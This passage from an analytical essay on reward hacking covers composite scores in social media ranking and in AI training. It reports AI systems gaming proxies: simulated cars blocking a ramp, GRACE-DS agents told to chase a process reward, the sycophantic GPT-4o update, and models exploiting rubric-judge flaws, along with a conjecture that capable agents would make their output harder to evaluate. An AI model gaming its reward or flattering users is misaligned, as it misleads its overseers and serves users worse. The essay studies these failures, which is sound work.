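The main proposition still holds, since its proof compares the indices with one another. As it predicts, the unmeasured quality gets less effort, 24% instead of 50%. Because of diminishing returns, however, the designer loses only about 4% of the best possible value. The proposition establishes the direction of the distortion but not its size.

### More tools and less coverage

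Wang and Huang's second claim is that reward hacking gets worse without limit as an agent gains tools. They assume, in their fifth axiom, that each tool adds a quality of its own, such as using it correctly, and that some pairs of tools add another, such as passing results properly from one to the other. If every pair matters, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities and 100 tools create at least 5,050. A team that can run five checks per tool could then cover at most 91% of the qualities for an agent with 10 tools, but at most 10% for an agent with 100.

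If the cost of evaluation is as Wang and Huang describe, coverage falls towards zero. They then conclude that the distortion must grow, but their main proposition doesn't show that more omissions mean more distortion. The table extends the earlier example to a large number of equally valued qualities. In one case, every measured quality keeps a reward weight of 0.8. In the other, the average reward weight across all qualities stays at 0.4, so the weight is concentrated on fewer qualities as coverage falls.

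| Share of qualities measured | Effort on each unmeasured quality, as a share of its best amount (reward weight stays at 0.8) | Value lost | Effort on each unmeasured quality, as a share of its best amount (weight concentrates) | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 3.8% | 47% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 82% | 2.4% | 29% | 24% |
| 1% | 98% | 0.3% | 6% | 67% |

In the first case, the distortion nearly disappears as coverage falls, because a few measured qualities can't draw much effort away from thousands of others. In the second, the claim holds. Wang and Huang's axioms don't determine which case applies. The second seems closer to the situation of an agent trained hard on one score, where a few signals determine its entire reward, no matter how many other qualities are important.

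They also consider the objection that a single overall score could cover everything, and reply that a single number carries only one dimension of feedback. But if that number were the designer's own weighted sum of all the qualities, maximising it would produce the best allocation. The company's count of usable reasons is a single number, and it would be a much better target than three signals that don't measure whether the reasons are usable. The allocation depends on which qualities affect the score, and by how much, rather than on how many numbers the evaluator reports.

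Wang and Huang conjecture that, beyond some level of capability, an agent would start working to make its output harder to evaluate. The interviewer, for instance, might produce transcripts too long and tangled for anyone to check. Making the agent more capable would help the designer up to a point, but could then leave the designer worse off. Wang and Huang say they haven't proved this.

### How much "inevitable" assumes

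Wang and Huang argue that rejecting the third axiom, that the evaluation steers the agent, would mean rejecting alignment itself, because training could then have no effect. That is a fair defence of the axiom, but the proof also depends on the formula for the agent's weights, in which the evaluation adds weight to the measured qualities and none to the rest. If total effort is fixed and each unit of effort serves only one quality, the unmeasured qualities must then receive less effort.

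Training an agent on a score may also improve qualities that the score leaves out. For example, if the company rewards the interviewer for getting specific answers about billing, the interviewer may learn to ask specific questions about everything. Wang and Huang accept that effort on one quality can improve related qualities that aren't measured, but argue that some distortion remains as long as the relationship is imperfect. They don't prove this extension or show how large the remaining distortion would be.

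Wang and Huang's proposition also compares the agent's allocation of effort with the best possible one, rather than with its earlier one. Suppose an agent originally divided one unit of effort equally, so the unmeasured quality got 0.5. A more capable version, with 2.2 units of effort and the weights from the example, would give that quality 24% of the total, or about 0.52. This is slightly more than before but far less than its best share of 1.1. Wang and Huang would still call this reward hacking. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, it would count only if the true reward fell below its original level.

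A different argument for pessimism doesn't depend on scarce effort. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* asks how much a designer would have to specify before a very capable agent could safely maximise a fixed objective based on outcomes. The information that the proxy carries about the designer's preferences must be at least

bits ≥ d ÷ p

where p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The other term, d, is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that grows with the gap between safe performance and what an agent would achieve by maximising an unrelated reward. If those two levels are 0.5 and 0.01, d is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a million, the designer needs at least 2.3 million bits, which would fit in a file of about 300 kilobytes. With p at one in a quadrillion, the file would be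 about 300 terabytes.

That bound assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. But a company that dislikes one empty interview will dislike most others like it, so it can specify a great deal with a few examples. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* includes a version in which groups of similar outcomes share a value, and argues that the requirement could still be enormous, because a whole group may be almost as hard to bring about as a single outcome in it. The paper accepts that most known cases of reward hacking have been benign and that designers can usually rule out a particular failure once they have found it, but failures nobody has thought of are difficult to rule out.

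## Evidence from social media feeds and AI agents

Researchers need a held-out measure as well as the score to test these arguments on a real system. FeedRec and AURA have no such measure, but most of the systems below have some form of one, ranging from a true reward written into a simulator to a few testers' feeling that a chatbot was slightly off.

### Facebook's points for interaction

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends, over passive reading and watching, and presented the change as good for users' well-being. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used internal documents to describe the scoring in a Wall Street Journal article, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a "significant"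 comment earned 30. Multipliers adjusted the points based on how the people involved were connected.

A long comment earns 30 points whether it congratulates or insults someone. Facebook's researchers warned in internal memos that this scoring was having unhealthy side effects on politics and news, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Some European political parties told the company they had shifted towards negative posts because those now did better. If they were right about the reason, this was a cobra effect, since the score changed what people posted as well as what the feed selected.

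Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed, which answers a broader accusation than the one in the memos. More relevantly, Lars Backstrom, an engineering executive, said that people will find some way to exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to deal with it.

The angry reaction is a more informative case, because Facebook changed the reaction's weight and looked at what happened. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post article by Merrill and Oremus (2021), reports that from 2017 the ranking counted every emoji reaction, including the angry one, as five likes. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic content. The company cut the weight in steps, reaching zero in September 2020. Its data scientists then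 found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, while their activity on the site didn't fall.

This looks like a wrong trade-off that a new weight could fix, because the bad posts stood out on a signal already in the score. But the public evidence comes from leaked documents and reporters' summaries, so outsiders can't check how large the improvement was or what else changed at the same time. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share political posts.

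### Twitter's published weights

Facebook's weights leaked, but Twitter published its own in 2023. Twitter's model predicted how likely a user was to take each of ten actions on a post, and the ranker multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results. Most of the weights in this table come from Social Media Today and the newsletter helloai.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reply, and the post's author engages with the reply | 75 |
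| Reply | 13.5 |
| Open the author's profile and like or reply to a post | 12 |
| Open the conversation and like or reply | 11 |
| Open the conversation and stay at least two minutes | 10 |
| Retweet | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Watch at least half of a video | 0.005 |
| Ask to see less of this, or mute or block the author | −74 |
| Report the post | about −369 |

Each weight multiplies the probability of an action, so a rare action with a large weight can add more to a post's score than a common one. Suppose a like is weighted 0.5 and a reply 13.5, and a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. The photo scores 0.05 + 0.027 = 0.077. A provocative political claim with a 2% chance of a like and a 1.5% chance of a reply scores 0.01 + 0.2025 = 0.2125, so it ranks above the photo. If a reply were weighted 1 instead of 13.5, the photo would rank higher,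 with 0.052 against 0.025.

The negative weights can reverse this. If the model also predicted a 1 in 2,500 chance that the political claim would be reported, the claim would lose about 0.148 and fall below the photo. So the large weight on replies doesn't by itself show that the feed favoured quarrels. Whether it did depends on how well the model predicted the reports and blocks that quarrels provoke.

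Accounts of the weights differ. New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) valued a reply at 27 retweets, but in the table it is worth 13.5 retweets, or 27 likes. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reports that Twitter replaced the weights after first publishing them, which may explain the difference. The *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a personal project that collects the figures, warns that the weights in production may also differ.

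CSMaP also noted that the release lacked key parameters, the trained model and the data. The missing data may matter most. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, two different algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two datasets, because the patterns in users' behaviour come from the data.

PPC Land (2026) reports that X (Twitter until July 2023) released new ranking code on 20 January 2026, after Elon Musk promised to publish it and to do so again every four weeks. xAI's documentation, *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), describes a single transformer (the kind of neural network behind chatbots) that ranks posts both from accounts a user follows and from elsewhere. An update on 15 May added a version of the pipeline that outsiders can run end to end. According to helloai, the developers say they have removed every hand-engineered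 feature and most of the hand-written rules.

Removing those features changes how X predicts what users will do, but X still uses a weighted sum. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes about sixty predictions in the current code, each multiplied by its own weight, with a like still at 0.5. That count comes from this post alone and is unconfirmed. If it is right, X combines many more signals than Twitter did in 2023, but in the same way.

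### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's ranking with a feed that used no engagement score. In February 2023, shortly before Twitter released its code, they recruited 806 users to install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranked feed would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged the tweets from both feeds, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see others like it, a measure of *stated preference*.

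The table shows the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate.

| Participants' judgment | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| The author is angry | +0.47 |
| The author is hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
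| The tweet made me angry | +0.27 |
| The tweet made me happy | +0.12 |
| Feels better about the other political side | −0.17 |

Overall, the ranking served people slightly better than no ranking. They wanted its tweets a little more, and reading them made people happier as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious. Earlier experiments at Twitter had also found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. The ranking did worse on politics. The political tweets it selected were angrier than those in the chronological feed, and people wanted them less.

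The difference on political tweets is hard to explain by whom people follow, since the chronological feed also reflects those choices. But it could come from something other than the engagement weights. Twitter's ranked feed also included posts from accounts that people didn't follow, which may account for some of the anger. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and judging about twenty tweets in a row may have tired them. Milli and colleagues repeated the judgments about tweets' content with GPT-4 and got similar results, which makes it less likely that participants misjudged the tweets.

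A third feed kept the ten tweets each person most wanted from the roughly twenty they had judged. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility than the engagement feed. But most of the improvement came from showing people fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards their own side. Hostility towards their opponents stayed about the same. Someone who thinks a feed should expose people to opposing views might not count this as progress. There may also have been few polite tweets from opponents to include, since there were only about twenty tweets to choose from and half had already been selected for engagement.

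The audit captured one moment, so it provides little evidence about lasting effects. In experiments on Facebook and Instagram that ran for up to three months, Guess and colleagues (2023) found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on how people felt about the two political sides in general. Those experiments could not show what happens when the ranking changes what everyone posts, which is what the European parties described.

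### Choices and considered wishes

Economists usually trust what people choose over what they say, because survey answers may not predict behaviour and people may tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. An engagement score likewise counts a click or a reply as a *revealed preference*, a sign that the user wanted the post.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, question this even for a platform that cares only about its users' happiness. In their model of media consumption, users have inconsistent preferences. An impulsive part of the user reaches for the next item, while a reflective part judges whether the time was well spent. The platform sees only the resulting behaviour, so it may observe long sessions from a user who gets very little out of them.

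Suppose a video site tries two changes, and each raises the average session from 20 minutes to 30. With the first, the site recommends better documentaries, and people are glad they stayed. With the second, it starts the next clip before people can decide to leave, and they regret the extra ten minutes. Both changes look equally good in the site's logs. Kleinberg and colleagues show that more engagement can make users happier or less happy, depending on which features of the content the platform changes to raise it.

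The model can also produce users who engage more and more and then abruptly quit. FeedRec's designers interpret a quick return as satisfaction, so they would find such a user's rising return rate reassuring until the user quit.

Asking for preferences doesn't help if the question is still about engagement. *PrefRec* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2022) replaces a hand-written reward with one learned from a teacher's comparisons of users' histories. The teacher, who may be a person or a program, prefers the history in which the user becomes more active. Xue and colleagues take rising activity as a sign that the user is satisfied with the recommendations, an assumption that Kleinberg and colleagues question. This method fits their aim of long-term engagement, but their results can't show whether users were better off.

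Platforms can ask users about individual posts instead, and Milli and colleagues report that many already do. Participants in a workshop of 18 experts covering seven large platforms agreed that using such surveys in ranking can help keep users. But survey answers are rare compared with clicks, so models predict them less well. Reducing hostile content need not lower engagement much either. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues in which showing hostile posts lower in Twitter feeds didn't reduce how much people liked and shared.

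### Users' values and the replies they write

A later study of X, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem of strangers' posts by looking only at posts from accounts that each user followed. The researchers examined which of these posts the algorithm promoted. They recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024 and measured how much each person cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. A language model trained on human judgments estimated which values each post expressed.

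The values in posts from followed accounts correlated positively with people's own values, with an average rank correlation of 0.302. The values that the algorithm promoted correlated negatively with people's own (−0.150), more so for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041). In a replication, the correlation was again negative for Democrats (−0.199) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.037), so the mismatch for Republicans is uncertain.

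Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. The posts people liked and reposted correlated with their values (0.22 to 0.41), but the posts they replied to barely did (−0.070 among Democrats and 0.056 among Republicans). People apparently reply to argue as well as to agree. If the algorithm treats those arguments as a sign of interest, it will show people more posts to argue with, and they will reply more.

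Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement that the researchers recorded, but under Twitter's 2023 weights they would supply between half and two thirds of the total points. Out of 100 likes, reposts and replies, the 6.8 replies would contribute about 92 points, at 13.5 points each. The other 93 actions would contribute about 47 points if they were all likes and 93 if they were all reposts. This is only a rough guide to the influence of replies, because the real system uses predictions rather than counts and X may have changed the weights by 2024.

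The evidence about replies is limited. The dataset with labelled values contained 961 acts of engagement by 149 people. At a reply rate of 6.8%, that is about 65 replies, divided between two parties. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test, such as lowering the weight on replies for some users.

Values are also an indirect measure of what someone wants from a feed. A person who cares about peace, for example, may want to read about a war. Milli and colleagues measured what people want more directly by asking whether they wanted more tweets like the one shown. On that measure, the ranked feed as a whole did slightly better.

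### Faulty rewards in simulated worlds

Researchers can define the true goal of a simulation, whereas nobody can specify exactly what a social media user wants. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine deliberately faulty rewards for agents in four simulated settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar management and an Atari game. They trained agents on the faulty rewards and scored them on the true ones.

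They sorted the faults into three kinds, all of which the interviewer's score can illustrate:

- *Wrong weights* (they call this misweighting): the proxy contains the right things in the wrong proportions. That is how design H, the quick questions, beat the six good ones.
- *Wrong concept* (an ontological fault): the proxy uses a different quantity to stand for the thing the designer cares about, as when words stand for reasons.
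- *Wrong scope*: the proxy measures the right thing over too small a part of the world, such as satisfaction only among customers who finish the call.

Pan and colleagues then made the agents stronger by giving them larger neural networks, more training, finer control over their actions or more accurate observations. Stronger agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than weaker ones. In some cases, agents past a certain size switched to a different kind of behaviour and the true reward dropped sharply.

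One such case involved cars joining a motorway from a ramp. The true goal was short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Larger networks learned to stop a self-driving car where it blocked the ramp, which can raise the average. Suppose three cars are waiting to join twenty on the motorway. If they join and everyone slows to 22 metres per second, the average is 22. If they stay stopped on the ramp and the twenty continue at 30, the average is about 26, even though the three cars never finish their journeys.

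This is the clearest example of gaming in this section, because the researchers knew both rewards exactly and could see one rise while the other fell. The experiments don't show how often designers make such mistakes, because Pan and colleagues chose the faults themselves. The agents were also small networks trained from scratch, so they had none of the knowledge about what people want that a language model learns from text.

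### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing doubtful ideas. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) is the company's own account.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. It says the choice of signals and their weights shape the result, but it hasn't published the weights. The update changed the use of memory and fresher data, and added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. OpenAI had judged each change beneficial by itself, but it believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting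 sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before release mostly failed to catch this. The model did well on standard automated tests, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users. But the trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage, which overlapped with the signal OpenAI had just added to training. A model that had learned to please people would do well on those measures. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. It decided to release the model based on the trial.

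Wang and colleagues group sycophancy with padding and excessive politeness as surface features that raise a learned reward without improving the answer. OpenAI's explanation adds a cause specific to composite scores. Adding new signals to the sum reduced the influence of the primary signal, even though that signal hadn't changed.

That explanation is plausible but hard to check, because OpenAI did not publish a comparison of versions trained with and without the thumbs signal, and said that memory may have made the effect worse in some cases. The main evidence is that the people who trained the model and could see the weights concluded that the balance between the signals was wrong.

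### GRACE-DS and agents told to chase the reward

Tsymbalov and colleagues tested eight language models on ten prediction tasks from the data-science benchmark GRACE-DS, such as forecasting which bank customers would leave. As an agent worked, it received a *process reward*, a weighted score for predictive performance, planning and code quality, less any penalties. At the end, the evaluator ran the agent's chosen model once on a hidden test. A result of 0 means the model did no better than a trivial baseline, and 1 means it matched a strong reference model.

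In two extra conditions, the researchers prompted the agent to maximise the process reward. In one of these, they also gave it the names of the criteria. They ran 480 episodes per condition.

| Condition | Process reward | Hidden-test quality, failures counted as 0 | Quality among runs with a result | Valid finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal instructions | 0.600 | 0.754 | 0.779 | 96.9% |
| Told to maximise reward | 0.602 | 0.704 | 0.737 | 95.6% |
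| Told to maximise reward, criteria named | 0.614 | 0.715 | 0.751 | 95.2% |

The agents gained almost nothing on the reward, and their scores on the hidden test fell by 0.04 to 0.05. Most of the drop came from worse models rather than unfinished runs, since quality also fell among the runs that produced a result.

Tsymbalov and colleagues checked whether their choice of weights was responsible by recalculating the reward for the same episodes with the weights on performance and code quality swapped. The recalculated reward, which left out the final submission, rose by 0.021 in the first condition and 0.026 in the second, and the uncertainty intervals excluded zero. So the agents had moved towards a higher score and lower quality under this weighting too. The recalculation can't show what the agents would have done if they had worked under the swapped weights from the start.

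Quality may instead have dropped because an instruction to chase a reward distracts a model from the task, whatever the reward contains. A fair comparison would need a prompt with an equally distracting but irrelevant goal. The agents also had no training on the reward and could take at most eight actions per episode, so the optimisation pressure was weak.

A stronger instruction helped the score even less. In 120 further episodes, agents were told to treat the reward as their only goal and deliberately not solve the task. Reward fell from 0.630 to 0.603 and hidden-test quality from 0.747 to 0.664. In 10 of 40 combinations of model and task, agents gained some extra reward that the checks missed, but the average advantage was only 0.008. The reward was probably hard to earn without solving the task because over half of it depends on predictive performance, measured on data whose answers the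 agent can't see.

The benchmark's main comparison shows a larger gap, even though no one was trying to exploit the reward. Tsymbalov and colleagues tested seven ways of organising the agent's work. An unstructured agent, which had no labelled stages to follow, earned the highest average process reward (0.647) but had the lowest hidden-test quality (0.527), so a company choosing a workflow by that reward would have picked the worst one. When the agent finished validly, its models were nearly as good as the best, but it did so only 69.2% of the time.

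How well the reward tracks quality depends on how one counts failed runs. Across the seven workflows, the correlation between average reward and hidden-test quality is 0.90 if quality covers only runs that produced a result, but 0.16 if failed runs count as zero. A held-out measure that leaves out failed runs can miss the same failures that the reward misses.

### Grading the cases

A grade depends on whose purpose is used to judge success. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* describes platforms whose business depends on holding attention and showing advertisements. If that was Twitter's purpose, a ranking that kept people on the site for longer served that purpose. The grades below are based on what the user or the person setting the task wanted.

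*Gaming* here means that the score rose while a measure of the purpose fell, and changing the weights wouldn't obviously fix the problem. A *wrong trade-off* means the harm was visible in a signal already included in the score, so different weights could reduce it.

| Case | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated cars blocking a ramp | Gaming | Average speed rose, journeys got longer, and the researchers knew both exactly |
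| GRACE-DS agents told to maximise reward | Mild gaming | Small gain in reward and clear loss on the hidden test, also with two weights swapped |
| Facebook's angry reaction | Wrong trade-off | Harmful content fell when the company set an existing weight to zero |
| GPT-4o update | Probably a wrong trade-off | New signals weakened one that had restrained flattery, by OpenAI's account |
| X's feed in 2024 | Possibly a wrong trade-off | Likes and reposts fitted users' values better than replies did, but nobody has tested other weights |
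| Twitter's feed in 2023, all tweets | Neither | Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets |
| Twitter's feed in 2023, political tweets | Cannot tell which | Users wanted the ranked tweets less, but the audit didn't vary the weights |
| Political parties on Facebook | Cannot tell | The parties described a change in their posts, with no comparison group |
| FeedRec, PrefRec and AURA | Cannot tell | The main results use the score itself or other measures of engagement |

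Some cases involve both a wrong trade-off and gaming. In Ichihara and colleagues' translation experiment, rescaling the rewards repaired most of the damage, which suggests that the trade-off was wrong. But the model also produced easy English that was scored as readable Japanese, which was gaming.

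## What a better reward definition fixes and what it leaves

Facebook reduced harmful content by changing one weight in its ranking, which worked because the worst posts drew angry reactions that the ranking already counted. The subscription company can't make design B (six good questions) outscore design G (two vague prompts) by changing weights, because G beats B on every signal in the score.

### Five repairs to the interviewer's score

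| Repair | Failure it removes | Effect on the interviewer | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | A wrong trade-off between signals | B overtakes H, the quick questions | G still wins |
| Rescaling and caps | Too much influence from a signal's spread or from a few extreme values | One 3,000-word speech no longer lifts the average | G still wins |
| Minimum thresholds, or a product in place of a sum | A strong signal making up for a weak one | A minimum of 30 words per answer rules out H | G passes every minimum that B passes |
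| A better measure of the same thing | A signal that rises without the thing it stands for | Counting words per call stops merged questions from paying | Long calls with little in them |
| A new signal for an omitted quality | Neglect of that quality | B overtakes G if relevance has enough weight | Designs that fool the new signal |

The first three repairs keep the signals and change only how the company combines them. If a higher signal never lowers the score, these repairs can't rank B above G. At best they can make the two tie, for instance by capping every signal at B's level.

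Constraints do help with other failures. A minimum of 30 words per answer excludes H whatever the weights are, because its answers average 12 words. But the company still has to pick the minimum, and 40 words would exclude B as well. *Correlated Proxies* makes the same objection to constraints in general, that they move the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints.

Multiplying rewards helps when an agent can score well on an easy reward alone. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) analyses an agent that chooses between an action that earns a main reward and one that earns an easier, auxiliary reward. If the scoring rule treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for the auxiliary reward even when the main one is zero, then under the paper's conditions the agent settles on the easier action. In one example, where the main reward makes up 90% of the true reward, the true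 reward rises at first and then falls towards 0.19, although the other action would have earned 0.83. Multiplying the two rewards removes the credit for earning only the auxiliary one.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) tested this in training. It gave a coding model one reward for passing an automatic check and another, from a second network, for resembling human solutions. On one task, cheating the check was easy for the model to learn and easy for the second network to detect. Adding the two rewards still rewarded the cheating, whereas multiplying them gave no reward once the second network had detected it. On a bug-fixing task, the choice between adding and multiplying made little difference.

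The fourth repair is to measure words per call instead of words per answer, which would better reflect how much a customer contributed. Suppose the company divides the total words in a call by 360, the equivalent of six answers of 60 words, and caps the result at 1. Design A, which has ten questions, then gets 1 for its 420 words, B gets 0.60 for 216, and G gets 0.27 for 96.

G no longer dominates B, but it still wins under the original weights, scoring 0.715 against 0.68 for A and 0.675 for B. If the company moves a tenth of the total weight from completion to richness, A wins with 0.72 and G drops to last place with 0.647. A yields 42 usable reasons per 100 invited, fewer than B's 48 but nearly three times as many as G. Changing the weights can now mostly fix a failure that no weights could fix under the old measure. An interviewer could still fill calls with repeated complaints, because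 the company still counts words.

### Adding a judge of relevance

For the fifth repair, suppose an AI judge reads each transcript and gives it a relevance score, Q, from 0 to 1. B averages 0.75 and G averages 0.20. The company gives relevance a weight of w and shrinks the old score to make room:

new score = (1 − w)S + wQ

B leads G by 0.55 on relevance and trails by 0.20 on the old score, so B wins when 0.55w is greater than 0.20(1 − w), which is when w exceeds about 0.27. The company sets w to 0.3, and the interviewer keeps searching until it finds design L, which uses leading questions.

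| Design | C | R | V | Q | Old score | New score, w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: six good questions | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.698 |
| G: two vague prompts | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.875 | 0.673 |
| L: leading questions | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.770 | 0.794 |

In Design L, the interviewer suggests reasons to customers. It says many customers left because the app kept logging them out, and asks whether that was a problem. Customers agree and elaborate a little, so their answers look specific and relevant to the judge. They may agree even when the suggested reason is wrong. In Barari and colleagues' survey, people accepted most of the categories a chatbot suggested to them, including many that human coders would have rejected.

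The repair put B ahead of G, but it also gave agents a reason to game the judge. L scores at least as well as B on all four signals, so giving relevance more weight can't put B ahead of L. B's lead over G is also small. If G raised its relevance from 0.20 to just 0.35, it would score 0.718 and overtake B again.

Someone who counted usable reasons in the transcripts might make the same mistake as the judge, because "the app kept logging me out" reads the same whether the customer or the interviewer brought it up first. The company's held-out measure would now have to count only reasons that the customer raised before the interviewer suggested any.

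The company could instead use the judge as a veto. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) does this for an image generator. When a detector recognises a known exploit in an image, it cancels any positive reward the image earned from a model of human preferences. An image without the exploit keeps its reward and gets nothing extra. The paper argues that a bonus for avoiding exploits would have created a new target. A veto on leading questions would defeat L in the same way if the detector recognised them, but the interviewer would still gain by finding leading questions that the detector missed.

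### When a proxy can't be hacked

The company could keep adding vetoes and signals to try to reach what Skalse and colleagues call an unhackable proxy, a score that never rises when a change in the agent's policy lowers the true reward. Whether such a proxy exists depends on which policies the agent can use.

A proxy is unhackable if it is constant, and so never ranks one policy above another, or if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. According to Skalse and colleagues' first theorem, these are the only unhackable proxies when the agent can use any *stochastic* policy, meaning one that may choose its actions by chance, and the true reward isn't constant.

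The reason is that expected reward is linear. It is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, each multiplied by how often the policy is expected to take that action there (counting later occasions for less). We can therefore picture a policy as a point whose coordinates are these frequencies, and a reward function as an uphill direction. From a point with room on every side, the agent can take a small step that raises one of the proxy and the true reward and lowers the other, unless both have the same uphill direction or one of them is flat.

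The interviewer's designs show what chance does. Suppose a proxy gives 1 point to A and B and 0 to G. If the interviewer can use only these three designs, the proxy is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse design above a better one. Now let the interviewer draw a design at random for each call:

| Policy | Proxy | Usable reasons per 100 invited |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.0 | 42 |
| B for 90% of calls, G for 10% | 0.9 | 44.7 |

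The proxy now ranks the worse policy first, so it is hackable, although the mistake costs fewer than three reasons.

Restricting the set of policies doesn't necessarily help. Skalse and colleagues show that the same result holds for policies that score close to the best on the proxy, and for policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets still contain small regions where a policy can change slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

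For finite sets of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues state in their second theorem that some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, as with the three designs above. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies' points must not all lie on one line. Along a line, every reward rises steadily, falls steadily or stays flat. Two rewards that aren't flat must therefore either agree completely or be exact opposites, so a partly informative proxy is impossible.

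A designer can't tell from the theorem which proxy is safe. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans any combination of three rooms, all equally valuable to its owner. A reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom is unhackable even though it omits the kitchen. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth more to the owner. Omitting rooms is safe here only if the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room the reward includes. To check that, the designer has to know the value of what the reward leaves out.

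Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked, since training may never move from one policy to another that scores higher on the proxy but is worse by the true reward. Their definition even counts policies that training would be very unlikely to find, such as one where a dishwashing robot solves climate change but scores badly on the proxy. *Correlated Proxies* calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" and focuses instead on whether optimising the proxy leaves the designer worse off than before.

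### Rewards built from weighted rubrics

Since 2025, developers have increasingly trained language models with *rubric rewards*, which are composite scores written for individual prompts. A rubric lists criteria, such as telling the user to call an ambulance, and gives each a weight. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. These rewards are hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, and recent experiments show when models hack them.

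In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known flaws in the reward used to train a 4-billion-parameter model on two datasets, one about following instructions and one about health. A second judge added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer contained a particular feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of dataset and feature. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction-following data and the fixed format in the health data, which the researchers suspect were too rare for the model to discover during training.

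In the six cases, exploitation began between steps 68 and 478 of training. It began earlier when the feature had tended to appear in good answers during the first 60 steps, presumably because training reinforced the feature along with the good answers. How easily the model could produce the feature also mattered. Exploitation of the fixed format spread more slowly, and the model could produce that format only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the required words, blessings or self-praise.

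The damage also varied. On a health benchmark, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a model trained without any planted flaw scored 47.4. The model that learned to praise itself fell to 36.1. The model that learned to use the favoured words scored 44.4 and the one that learned to use blessings scored 43.2, so both lost much of the benefit of training but still did slightly better than the untrained model. *Correlated Proxies* would not count those two as reward hacking if the untrained model were the baseline.

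Better measurement helps a great deal. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. Three stronger models checked the same answers against the same rubrics. With the weaker judge, the share of newly credited criteria that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit for meeting one half of a two-part criterion, but the weaker one made about seven times as many.

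Even with the better judge, the answers got worse in ways that the rubrics barely covered. When the three stronger models compared medical answers using the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubrics they preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher on completeness but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness.

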